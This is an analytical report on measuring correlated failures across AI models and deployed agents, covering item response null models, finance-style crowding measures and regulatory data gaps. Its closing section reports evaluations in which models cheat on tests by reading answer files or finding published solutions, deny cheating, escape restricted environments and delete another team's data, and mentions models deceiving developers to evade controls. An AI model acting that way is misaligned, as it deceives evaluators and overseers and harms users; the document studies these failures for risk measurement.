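| Method B's failure rates on the same two halves | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 1% and 19% | 0.0181 |
| 5% and 15% | 0.0145 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.0100 |
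| 19% and 1% | 0.0019 |

In the last row, each method is good at what is hard for the other, so the versions fail together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible. But in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system. They mention two sets of experimental data. One gave a positive correlation between what is hard for one method and what is hard for the other, while the second gave a negative correlation, but in what they call a rather contrived case, based on an experiment with deliberately planted errors.

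Littlewood and colleagues point out that the difficulty of an input depends on how people build the software, and the same is true of AI. Credit notes with bracketed amounts were hard for all five invoice products because of the model they shared. A product built on another model might read them easily.

### Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers

Littlewood and colleagues thought it would rarely be possible to estimate θ(x), because this requires many independently written versions of the same program. AI leaderboards seem to solve this problem, since they record how dozens or hundreds of models answered the same questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) used this approach on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied, Helm and Hugging Face. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

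Their null model comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

pᵢⱼ = Φ(aᵢ sⱼ + dᵢ)

where sⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Once the analyst knows these values, the theory assumes that the models' answers are independent.

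The next step is to subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correlation between two models' differences is their residual correlation.

Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 10% chance on a hard one, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model gets half of the questions wrong on average. If their errors are independent within each difficulty level, both are wrong on (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 41% of questions, compared with 25% if their errors were independent across the whole test. Their error correlation is therefore 0.64. A null model that includes only ability predicts a 50% chance of error on every question, so the whole 0.64 is counted as excess correlation. If the null model also includes difficulty, the residual correlation is zero.

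Jo and colleagues applied four null models to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Two were the baselines used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, which don't account for question difficulty. The other two were item response models, one with difficulty and one without. The three null models without difficulty all left substantial excess correlation. Including difficulty made the excess much smaller, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

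Some of this reduction is built into the method. The fit chooses each question's difficulty so that the models' remainders on that question roughly cancel. If the remainders of m models always add up to zero, the variance of their sum is also zero. When every remainder has the same variance σ², this means that mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = 0, and so

average residual correlation = −1/(m − 1)

For 72 models, the average residual correlation is about −0.014. It would be the same if every model shared a serious flaw, because the fit would treat the questions that expose the flaw as hard. So the average is almost no evidence of whether the models as a group are too similar. The residuals can still show that some pairs are more alike than others.

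### Adding more varied models

Jo and colleagues' other experiment shows this problem. They estimated difficulty using only OpenAI's models on Helm, and found almost no residual correlation among them, although these models probably share designs and training data. As they added models from other developers and estimated difficulty again, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared.

They found the same pattern in a task where they could control the models' similarity. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When the data included only the forests, their errors looked unrelated, and the fit treated many cases as either very easy or very hard. When the other models were added and got some of the seemingly hard cases right,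 difficulty could no longer explain the forests' mistakes in the fit.

An analyst who tested only the five invoice products from earlier would make the same error. Because all five misread bracketed credit notes, the analyst would conclude that such notes are hard to read. As Jo and colleagues put it, "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists." Adding a product that reads the notes correctly would show that the five share a weakness.

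Adding models can also make systems appear to share flaws when they don't. In the last stage of the income experiment, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models that had the same chance of success on every case. Such models fail as often on clean invoices as on smudged ones. Adding enough of them would make the smudged invoices look easier than they are, and the real products' failures on them would then look like a shared flaw. Jo and colleagues used the artificial models to illustrate a world where all cases are equally hard, but an analyst of real systems should add only models that could plausibly do the job.

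### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of agreement, some null model can explain it. They give every case a hidden label that lists which systems will fail on it. For five invoice products, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible labels. Once the label is known, each product's chance of failure is either 0 or 1, so learning that one product failed adds no information about the others. The products are therefore independent given the label, even if all five always fail together.

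No analyst would use such a null model, but many others fall between it and a sensible one. For example, item response theory can give each AI model several abilities instead of one. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities from 1 to 64, residual correlations on both leaderboards shrank towards zero. A second theorem shows that this must happen if the null models eventually become flexible enough to match the data. So a low residual correlation is reassuring only if the sources of agreement included in the null model are harmless.

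To check this, Jo and colleagues looked at what a second ability represented. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that did not match overall accuracy. The clusters seemed to follow the models' developers and families, so controlling for the second ability would have removed the similarity that the study was meant to measure. Including it in the null model would have been reasonable if one cluster had been better at mathematics and the other at reading, but the results by question type did not support that explanation. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models have more in common than difficulty explains.

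On Helm, the two abilities merged into one that closely tracked accuracy. This could mean that Helm's models differ only in how good they are, or that they are too similar to identify what they share from the data. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

### Difficulty as people experience it

Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people who had answered it disagreed, rather than estimating it from the models.

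Kohli divided the 1,000 items into three bands of difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each band. This kept every model's error rate in each band but broke any other link between the models. The average error correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way accounts for about 15% of the original figure.

Kohli also simulated the models voting independently within each band. The majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was actually right 72%. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap. With ten narrower bands, they explained 13.5%, and on two similar sets of items, up to about a third.

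Human annotators provide another comparison. Their effective number of 5.8 comes from simulated groups of ten, where each member's answer to an item was drawn at random from the answers people had given. The draws are independent, so any correlation between the simulated people comes from differences between items, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. This effective number implies a correlation of about 0.08, so items that are hard for people produce much less correlation among people than the nine models show.

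The models also shared errors on items that people found easy. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was 2.67, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They wrongly labeled 26 of those as contradictions when most people saw none, which looks like a shared tendency. However, 36 of the 51 items came from the third on which people disagreed most, so ambiguity clearly played some part.

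Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It captures ambiguity better than it captures the effort needed to reach an answer, and grouping items into bands by level of disagreement makes it coarser. Better measures might explain more of the correlation. But the models share so many errors on the items where people agreed that difficulty for people seems unlikely to explain most of it.

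### Whether the two findings conflict

Jo and colleagues found that difficulty explains much of the excess agreement, while Kohli found that it explains little. The two studies tested different models on different questions, and they also defined difficulty differently. Jo and colleagues counted a question as hard if many models failed on it, whereas Kohli counted a question as hard if people disagreed about it. Both findings can be true if models tend to struggle with the same questions as each other, but not with the same questions as people.

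The correlation in Kohli's data is no larger than model-based difficulty could produce. The nine models were wrong on 32% of items on average. If half of the items defeated 3% of models and the other half defeated 62%, Eckhardt and Lee's formula would give an error correlation of about 0.40 with no other link between the models. A method that estimated difficulty from these nine models would therefore probably attribute most of their correlation to it. The same errors could support very different conclusions:

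| Null model | Average correlation among Kohli's nine models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.39 |
| Difficulty measured from people's disagreement | 0.39, of which the bands explain 0.06 |
| Difficulty estimated from the same nine models | Close to −1/8, or about −0.13 |

The last figure follows from the arithmetic above and is not a result that Kohli reports.

But a single scale of difficulty could not explain everything in Kohli's data. The models had similar error rates, so if difficulty were the only link between them, every pair would have about the same correlation. Instead, the correlations ranged from 0.16, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, to 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This range is much wider than chance would produce with 1,000 items, so some pairs must share something that the others do not.

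Model-specific difficulty may or may not be a harmless explanation for shared failures, depending on what the analyst wants to know. If nine models fail on a sentence that most people read correctly, calling the sentence "hard for models" describes their shared weakness without explaining it. This kind of agreement is a concern for an organisation that plans to replace human readers with several models.

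### The comparison with comomentum

Jo and colleagues removed difficulty before looking for monoculture, much as Lou and Polk removed market movements before computing comomentum. But Lou and Polk could measure the market using many shares outside the group they were studying. If they had instead subtracted the winners' average return from each winner, the average remaining correlation would have been slightly negative no matter how crowded the trade was. Estimating difficulty from the models under study has the same effect. Subtracting difficulty can also hide a weakness that most models share, just as subtracting the size factor can hide a crowd of investors in small companies.

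Analysts can more easily identify how much share prices would move together without momentum investors than how much AI models would agree without shared training data. Share prices would still rise and fall with the economy, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how hard a question would be for models that had not learned from the same data. People's answers are one substitute, but people and models can find different questions hard for reasons unrelated to training data.

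Neither kind of adjusted correlation measures total risk. An investor loses money in a general market fall even if comomentum is low, and a firm still pays the wrong amounts when both of its invoice products misread smudged scans.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

A firm that wants to know how often a second product would miss the first one's mistakes needs the raw rate of joint failure on cases like its own, unadjusted for difficulty. In the example with easy and hard inputs, that rate is 0.0181, regardless of why the hard inputs are hard. Null models matter for questions about causes, such as whether a shared foundation model makes joint failures more common.

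One way to study why systems fail together is to compare pairs that share a developer or base model with pairs that do not, on the same cases and at similar accuracy. Both kinds of pair face the same hard cases, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out and does not have to be estimated. In Kohli's study, the two pairs of models from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The difference is small, and two pairs are too few to conclude much from. This comparison also cannot detect a flaw that every model has.

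To look for such a flaw, the analyst needs a baseline from outside the group. The possible baselines answer different questions:

| Baseline | Agreement it treats as expected | What the remaining agreement could indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's accuracy | Overlap by chance | Hard cases, shared flaws or both |
| Difficulty for people | Failures on cases that people also find hard | Weaknesses that models share but people do not |
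| Difficulty for models outside the group | Failures common to most models | Weaknesses particular to this group |
| Difficulty for the group itself | Nearly everything the whole group has in common | Closer links between some pairs than others |

Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to decide which null models are reasonable, comparing the results across them and investigating any differences. A defensible report would therefore start with the raw joint-failure rate and error correlation, then give the results under at least two baselines and explain why the analyst chose them. It would list the models used to estimate difficulty and repeat the estimate with each developer's models left out in turn. If the conclusion changes, as it did when Jo and colleagues moved from OpenAI's models to all of Helm, the analyst should report that instead of a single preferred figure.

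A study of correlated failure should also report how far the systems are from complete agreement, because "more than independent" could describe anything from a slight resemblance to one model making every decision. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 language models with both independence and complete agreement, using six prediction tasks and four prompt wordings. The models were more similar than unrelated decision-makers would be, but they rarely all excluded the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the wording changed.

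## How could each crowding measure be computed for deployed AI agents?

Investors can estimate crowding from public filings and prices. But companies rarely publish which models their AI agents run on, and an agent's mistakes have no market price, so most of the data for a crowding measure would have to come from the companies that build, sell and use the agents.

Some of the measures already exist in part. Kohli has calculated the equivalent of the absorption ratio for a panel of nine models, and insurers and financial regulators have suggested ways to track shared suppliers and switching times. The other formulas are proposals that have not been tested on deployed agents.

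### Four agents and 100 invoices

Suppose four agents each process the same 100 invoices. Agents A and B run on one foundation model, and C and D run on another. Each agent gets 10 invoices wrong:

| Agents that fail | Invoices |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Only A and B | 5 |
| Only C and D | 5 |
| One agent from each model | 4 (one for each possible pair) |
| A single agent | 4 (one for each agent) |
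| All four | 2 |

A and B fail together on seven invoices, five that only they get wrong and two that every agent gets wrong. C and D also fail together on seven. Two agents on different models, such as A and C, fail together on three. If failures were independent, any two agents would fail together on about one.

For results recorded as success or failure, the error correlation is

ρᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

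where pᵢ is agent i's failure rate and pᵢⱼ is the rate at which agents i and j fail together. Two agents on the same model have a correlation of (0.07 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.67, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.22. The average over all six pairs is 0.37, so the effective number is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.37), or 1.9.

This calculation counts the agents equally, although some may do far more work than others. If vᵢ is agent i's share of the work, a weighted version is

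N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢvⱼρᵢⱼ

where each agent's correlation with itself is 1. If A and B each do 40% of the work and C and D do 10% each, the effective number falls to 1.6. Part of that fall has nothing to do with shared errors. Even if all four agents failed independently, this division of work would lower the effective number from 4 to 2.9.

### Overlap in models, tools and data

Two agents overlap if they depend on the same base models, tools or data sources, just as two funds overlap if they hold the same shares. To measure this for base models, an analyst could list the fraction of each agent's actions that uses each model, then calculate the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between the lists for agents i and j, as for two funds' portfolios. An agent that uses model X for 70% of its actions and model Y for 30% has a similarity of 0.92 to an agent that uses only X, and 0.39 to one that uses only Y.

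Tools and data sources need their own lists because they can fail separately from base models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) mentions a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. It affected every agent on the platform and could have leaked customers' records. A list of base models would not have revealed that exposure.

The average similarity should give more weight to agents that do more work:

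overlap = Σ vᵢvⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ vᵢvⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of different agents. In the four-agent example, the overlap in base models is 0.33 if the agents do equal work. It rises to 0.52 if A and B each do 40% of the work.

Trout and colleagues, who include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, propose a simpler form of this measure. They want insurers to record what proportion of agents relies on the same three model developers, the same cloud companies, and the same tools and data sources. They also want a map of the traffic between agents. They are right that "currently nobody is systematically tracking" these figures, though their lead writer works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and would benefit from such data.

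They do cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of deployments. This combined share leaves the overlap quite uncertain. If the three companies split 80% equally, two randomly chosen deployments would share one of them as a supplier about 21% of the time. If one company had 60% and the others 10% each, the figure would be 38%.

Another simple version comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests counting the financial institutions that use each popular model and recording the model's features and training data. This information would be easier to collect than the volume of actions, but a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings would count as much as one that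 uses it to approve loans.

The comparison with shareholdings is limited because two funds with identical portfolios earn identical returns before costs, while agents with identical components can behave differently if their instructions differ. Agents can also grow less alike after purchase. Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions.

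Agents can also fail alike without having any listed component in common. Kohli kept only the best judge from each of seven model families, so no two judges shared a developer, yet the effective number of judges dropped from 2.18 to 1.93. Some of the drop came from having seven judges instead of nine, but the average correlation must also have risen, from 0.39 to about 0.44. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges err on the same hard items.

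An overlap measure is better at showing how far an outage or a faulty update could spread than at estimating how often agents make the same mistakes.

### Errors that agents on one model share

For agents on one model, the counterpart of comomentum is the error correlation left after removing the difficulty of the tasks, much as Lou and Polk removed market movements. The calculation could have four steps:

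1. Give the same tasks to the agents on the model and to a comparison group of agents on other models.
2. Use only the comparison group to estimate how likely each agent is to fail each task, given its overall accuracy.
3. Subtract that probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
4. Correlate what remains for each agent with the average of what remains for the other agents on its model, then average these correlations.

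In symbols,

residual error correlation = (1/N) Σ Corr(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ), with rᵢ = eᵢ − p̂ᵢ

where eᵢ is agent i's result on a task, p̂ᵢ is its estimated probability of failure, and r₋ᵢ is the average remainder for the other agents. Anyone who wants to use the result in the effective-number formula should average the correlations between pairs of agents instead.

The outcome depends heavily on which tasks count as hard. Suppose all the failures in the four-agent example are on 20 smudged invoices. Each agent fails on half of these, so two independent agents would fail together on five. A and B fail together on seven, which gives a correlation of +0.4 within the smudged invoices. A and C fail together on only three, which gives −0.4. But if a reviewer judged 40 invoices to be smudged, including those 20, the correlations would be quite different:

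| Invoices compared | Agents on the same model | Agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 40 smudged | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 20 smudged | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The same failures can make agents on different models look somewhat alike, almost unrelated or complementary, depending on the row. In every row, agents on the same model look more alike than agents on different models, so the comparison between the two columns is more reliable than any single figure.

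Unlike comomentum, its counterpart for AI agents, residual error correlation, would not measure the size of the crowd. If a thousand more customers sign up for a model, the correlation stays the same, although many more tasks depend on the model. An analyst would need both the correlation and the volume of work that depends on the model to judge how much could go wrong.

The measure might still help uncover a hidden link, such as the possible one between the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues compared. If two vendors' agents had a high residual correlation, that would be a reason to ask whether they use the same base model.

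Collecting the data is harder than computing the measures, because deployed agents rarely handle the same tasks. Vendors could run a common set of test invoices through their live products. In Kohli's study, the effective number stabilized at about 200 items, but those models were wrong about a third of the time. Agents that fail on 5% of tasks would need roughly 1,300 items to produce as many errors.

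Another option is to correlate the agents' daily failure rates on whatever work they happen to do, but this requires many tasks. Suppose two agents each handle 200 tasks a day and fail on 5% of them on average. Changes in their shared model move both underlying failure rates together, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points to each agent's daily rate. The measured correlation would be only 0.30, even though the underlying rates are perfectly correlated. With 2,000 tasks a day, it would be 0.81.

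### The main patterns in errors and decisions

The absorption ratio is the measure that can be applied most directly to AI agents. In Kohli's panel, the largest component of the nine judges' errors accounted for 4.17 of 9 units of variance, or 46%. The reciprocal of that share gives an effective number of 2.16 judges, almost the same as the 2.18 calculated from the average correlation.

In the four-agent example, the largest component is the tendency of all four agents to fail together. Its share of the variance is

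(1 + 0.67 + 2 × 0.22) / 4 = 53%

The second component accounts for 31% and separates invoices on which A and B fail from those on which C and D fail. The remaining sixth comes from differences between agents on the same model. An analyst who did not know which models the agents used could guess from the second component that the agents formed two pairs.

Small samples exaggerate the largest component's share of the variance. If four agents were independent, that share would be 25% with unlimited tasks. With only 100 tasks, chance correlations would typically raise it to about 30%.

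Analysts can also apply this measure to decisions, so it is useful where no right answer exists. They could record whether each agent paid or held an invoice, or how much of a stock each trading agent bought. But good agents agree on clear cases, so a high ratio may reflect competence. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers may eventually track the "psychologies" of agents, such as how readily they flatter or cooperate. They call the study of these tendencies an open research question.

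Changes over time would probably be more informative than a single reading. For example, if an update to the first model made A and B fail on exactly the same 10 invoices, the largest component's share would rise from 53% to 58%. Neither customer would notice anything, because A and B would each still fail on 10 invoices, three of them together with C.

The readings would have to be frequent. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because it flattered users too much. An analyst who ran the tests once a quarter could easily have missed the change.

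The tasks also need to stay comparable from one measurement to the next. If the firms in the example stopped sending 50 of the invoices that every agent reads correctly, the top component's share would fall from 53% to 47%, even though no model had changed. Repeating a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but developers may eventually train their models on those tasks.

Even a well-run series of tests would miss how agents affect each other if each agent is tested separately, because they cannot mislead each other or compete for the same goods. The original ratio includes such effects among investors, since share prices already reflect how investors react to each other.

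### Time to replace a failed model

Days-ADV divides the crowd's holdings by the amount that changes hands on a normal day. The counterpart for agents is the affected work divided by the daily capacity of the people and substitute models that could take it over. Switching also takes time, so a fuller version is

T = S + W / K

where S is the time needed to notice the failure and arrange a replacement, W is the work to take over or redo, and K is the spare capacity per day. The FSB has proposed part of this measure. Its suggested indicators include estimates of the cost of switching between AI services and the time it takes.

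Suppose the four agents handle 10,000 invoices a day, of which A and B handle 8,000, and the model behind A and B goes down. Staff can process 600 extra invoices a day, and C and D can take on another 1,000 between them. Together they would need five days to process one day of A and B's work. If the outage lasted two days, the firms would have a backlog of 12,800 invoices when it ended and would need another eight days to clear them.

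A fault that nobody notices can take much longer to fix. Suppose A and B keep working but misread 2% of their invoices for 30 days. Only 4,800 invoices are wrong, but if nobody can tell which ones, the firms must recheck all 240,000. At 1,600 a day, that would take 150 days.

A substitute helps only if it gets the affected tasks right. C fails on three of the ten invoices that A gets wrong, so sending A's failures to C would correct seven of them. Sending them to B would correct only three.

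Crowding can affect the substitutes as well. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build applications on foundation models keep a standby connection to a second developer. If four firms rely on the same standby and it has room for only one, each firm's plan looks sound on its own, but only one firm can use the standby at a time. A supervisor who added up the spare capacity in the four plans would count the same capacity four times. That capacity may also have shrunk by the time the firms need it, much as trading volume can fall in a sell-off.

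Firms that leave a failed model can use up the capacity of its substitutes. Unlike investors leaving a crowded trade, however, they do not directly harm those that stay, and may relieve an overloaded service. The developer of a substitute model can also add computers, whereas sellers in a falling market cannot create buyers.

For some actions, adding capacity does not help. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that detecting and reversing errors cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This result follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept the harmful action, but the assumption fits payments that nobody can recall. Time to exit is not a useful measure for those payments.

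### Measures with no clear counterpart

Two components of MSCI's crowding score do not carry over to AI agents. One is the valuation spread, because the developer of an AI model sets its price, so customers do not bid it up. A high price may only mean that the model is good or costly to run. The FSB suggests tracking the relative cost and performance of AI services, but as a guide to how easily one service could replace another.

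The other is short interest, because no market exists for betting against a model's accuracy. Insurance premiums might one day provide similar information, if insurers charged more to cover agents on a popular model. For now, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers mostly protect themselves by refusing to cover large outages at model developers and by limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Premiums therefore provide little information about shared failure.

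### Who holds the data

The data needed for these measures are scattered among several kinds of company.

| Measure | Data needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Each agent's actions by model version, tool and data source | Vendors have most of it for their own agents. Developers can count calls to their own models. |
| Residual error correlation | Several agents' results on the same tasks, with right answers | Usually nobody. Users may learn the right answers for their own work. |
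| Top component's share | The same results, or a record of decisions | Vendors and users have decisions for their own agents only. |
| Time to exit | Volume of work, switching time and spare capacity | Users know what their staff can do. Developers know their spare computing capacity. |

Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies don't pass on information about risks. They add that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or that a risk may arise only when two companies' products work together. Forcing each company to disclose what it knows would therefore solve only part of the problem.

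### Surveys and supplier registers

Financial authorities have thought about this more than most regulators, but they still have little data. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data on AI annually, and none collected it more often. Most of their surveys of firms were voluntary and generally excluded AI developers.

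Few of these authorities collected information on whether AI makes market participants act alike. The FSB says direct indicators, such as a measure of interactions between AI models or the results of stress tests, are "not currently available". It offers proxies instead, including the number of institutions using each model and the degree to which AI acts without human approval. It had difficulty identifying any specific indicators for misaligned systems.

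The surveys also allow inconsistent answers. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. An overlap measure built on these answers would miss many shared models.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the FSB, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the times UK firms named a supplier in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. These percentages suggest growing concentration, but they can't be used as the weights in the overlap formula because they don't measure how much work each supplier's models did.

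Outages may help outsiders measure how much services depend on a shared model. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Analysts could similarly look for services that slow down or stop when a particular model does. This would reveal some shared dependence without access to private records, but it would not show whether the services make the same mistakes.

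In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by its scientific advisers (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). The report points out that ordinary stress tests capture shared models poorly. These tests often trace losses through a table of what banks owe each other. Two banks that have never done business have a zero in that table, even if they use the same model to approve loans.

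Cecchetti and colleagues also describe a legal obstacle. AI developers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU, so the EU authorities responsible for financial stability lack jurisdiction over them. The report recommends more expertise for supervisors, new ways of sharing data and cooperation across borders. These steps would make measurement easier but would not determine what to measure.

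The register that financial firms must keep under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is the closest equivalent to a filing on holdings. It covers every contract for technology services with an outside supplier. Firms use a template in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) to identify and rank the suppliers in the chain behind each service. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these include outside companies that supply a technology firm in the same banking group as the reporting firm. A supervisor could combine the registers to find a model developer that many different vendors depend on.

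However, the *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024), from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), explains that firms need to give details of subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. If a bank's invoice software doesn't count as critical, the register may list the vendor but not the developer of the underlying model. This could leave out many agents, since the FSB reported in October 2025 that financial firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions. The FSB also notes that firms often use pre-trained models without any formal contract, so a register of contracts would miss those too.

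The registers also contain some information on time to exit. SureCloud, which sells compliance software, lists fields for whether a firm could replace a service and whether it has a written exit plan. These answers show that a firm has considered leaving, but not how long leaving would take if every other customer left on the same day.

### Incident reports and outside assessors

New laws on the most advanced models address the problem through incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe by doing so. Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. State officials might be the first to notice if two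 developers reported similar deceptions in the same month.

Routine errors fall far below these thresholds. If five companies overpaid a supplier because of the same misread credit note, they would not have a critical safety incident to report. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues expect much of that information to stay with regulators. They doubt companies will voluntarily report near misses that could harm their reputations, and they recommend a shared database that combines public reports with insurers' claims.

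Even a complete record of incidents is a poor source for calculating correlations, because it leaves out the successes. In the four-agent example, a log of every invoice on which at least one agent failed would contain 20 entries. Correlations calculated from those entries alone would be +0.4 for agents on the same model and −0.4 for agents on different models. Judging from the log, A and C would seem to fail together less often than independent agents would, when they actually fail together three times as often.

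Outside assessors now work inside some laboratories and can see more than any regulator's form would show. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees' access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Both companies can redact some of what the assessors publish.

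METR works with both companies, so it might be able to give their models the same tests and compare failures task by task, if its agreements allow that. This could be especially valuable for alignment failures, which developers may discover before a model goes on sale. But an assessor at a laboratory does not normally see customers' agents, which have their own instructions, tools and documents.

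### Data that nobody collects

None of these sources provides a table like the one that began the four-agent example, with several deployed agents' results on the same tasks, including the tasks that every agent got right. Without such data, nobody can calculate the error correlation, the residual correlation or the top component's share for deployed agents. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, also lacked such data. Their parameters are illustrative, and they call calibration with data from deployed agents and markets "the central open problem".

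These sources also lack data on the volume of work. A survey can show that 50 banks use a model, and a register can show which vendors sell it to them, but neither records how many payments or loan decisions depend on a particular version. None of these sources gives the total spare capacity that would remain if many firms switched at once.

A supervisor could collect some of the missing data at modest cost. Each month, it could send the same 1,300 test invoices to every major vendor and ask for the agent's answers, the model version behind them and the number of real invoices the agent processed. The vendors would not have to reveal customers' data or how their products work. Some might prepare their agents for the test, and the results would not cover agents that write code or trade shares. But the supervisor could calculate the correlations, the top component's share and the weighted effective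 number for at least one kind of work.

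## Do alignment failures occur together across models?

An agent that marks invoices as checked without opening them has an alignment failure, because it is acting against what its users intend, whereas one that misreads a credit note has made a mistake. Researchers have found the same kinds of alignment failure in models from most of the leading developers, but they have mostly reported how often each model misbehaves, not whether different models misbehave in the same situations.

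Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Many models share a type of failure, such as cheating on tests.
- A model that behaves badly in one way tends to behave badly in others.
- Models misbehave in the same situations or at the same time.

Failures are correlated when models tend to fail in the same situations and at the same times, not just in the same way. Suppose a firm runs two agents on the same 100 invoices, and each agent marks ten as checked without opening them. The agents share a type of failure whichever invoices they skip. If they skip the same ten, neither agent has opened those invoices, but if the invoices they skip don't overlap, each invoice has been opened by at least one agent.

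### Shared types of failure

Cheating is the best-documented example. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. The institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

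A larger test gave similar results. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated at least once under the ordinary instructions. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read answer files that the testers had left accessible. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

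Other kinds of misbehaviour are less universal. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose harmful actions under pressure. Nearly all the models tested were prone to escaping a restricted environment into the host computer and to dominating other agents, but their propensity for some other harmful actions varied widely.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It shows how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told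 to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These rates only loosely limit how often two models cheat together. If one cheats at rate a and the other at rate b, the chance that both cheat when given the same scenario can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

| Pair of models | Cheating rates | Lowest possible rate for both | Rate if independent | Highest possible rate for both |
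|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5 | 8.0% and 14.1% | 0% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.9% |

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both cheat so often that they must sometimes cheat in the same cases. For each of the other two pairs, the published rates are consistent with any amount of overlap, from none to every case in which the model that cheats less does so.

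For the models that cheat least, even the full results might include too few instances of cheating to estimate a correlation. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that it cheated only once, in one of five runs of a single scenario.

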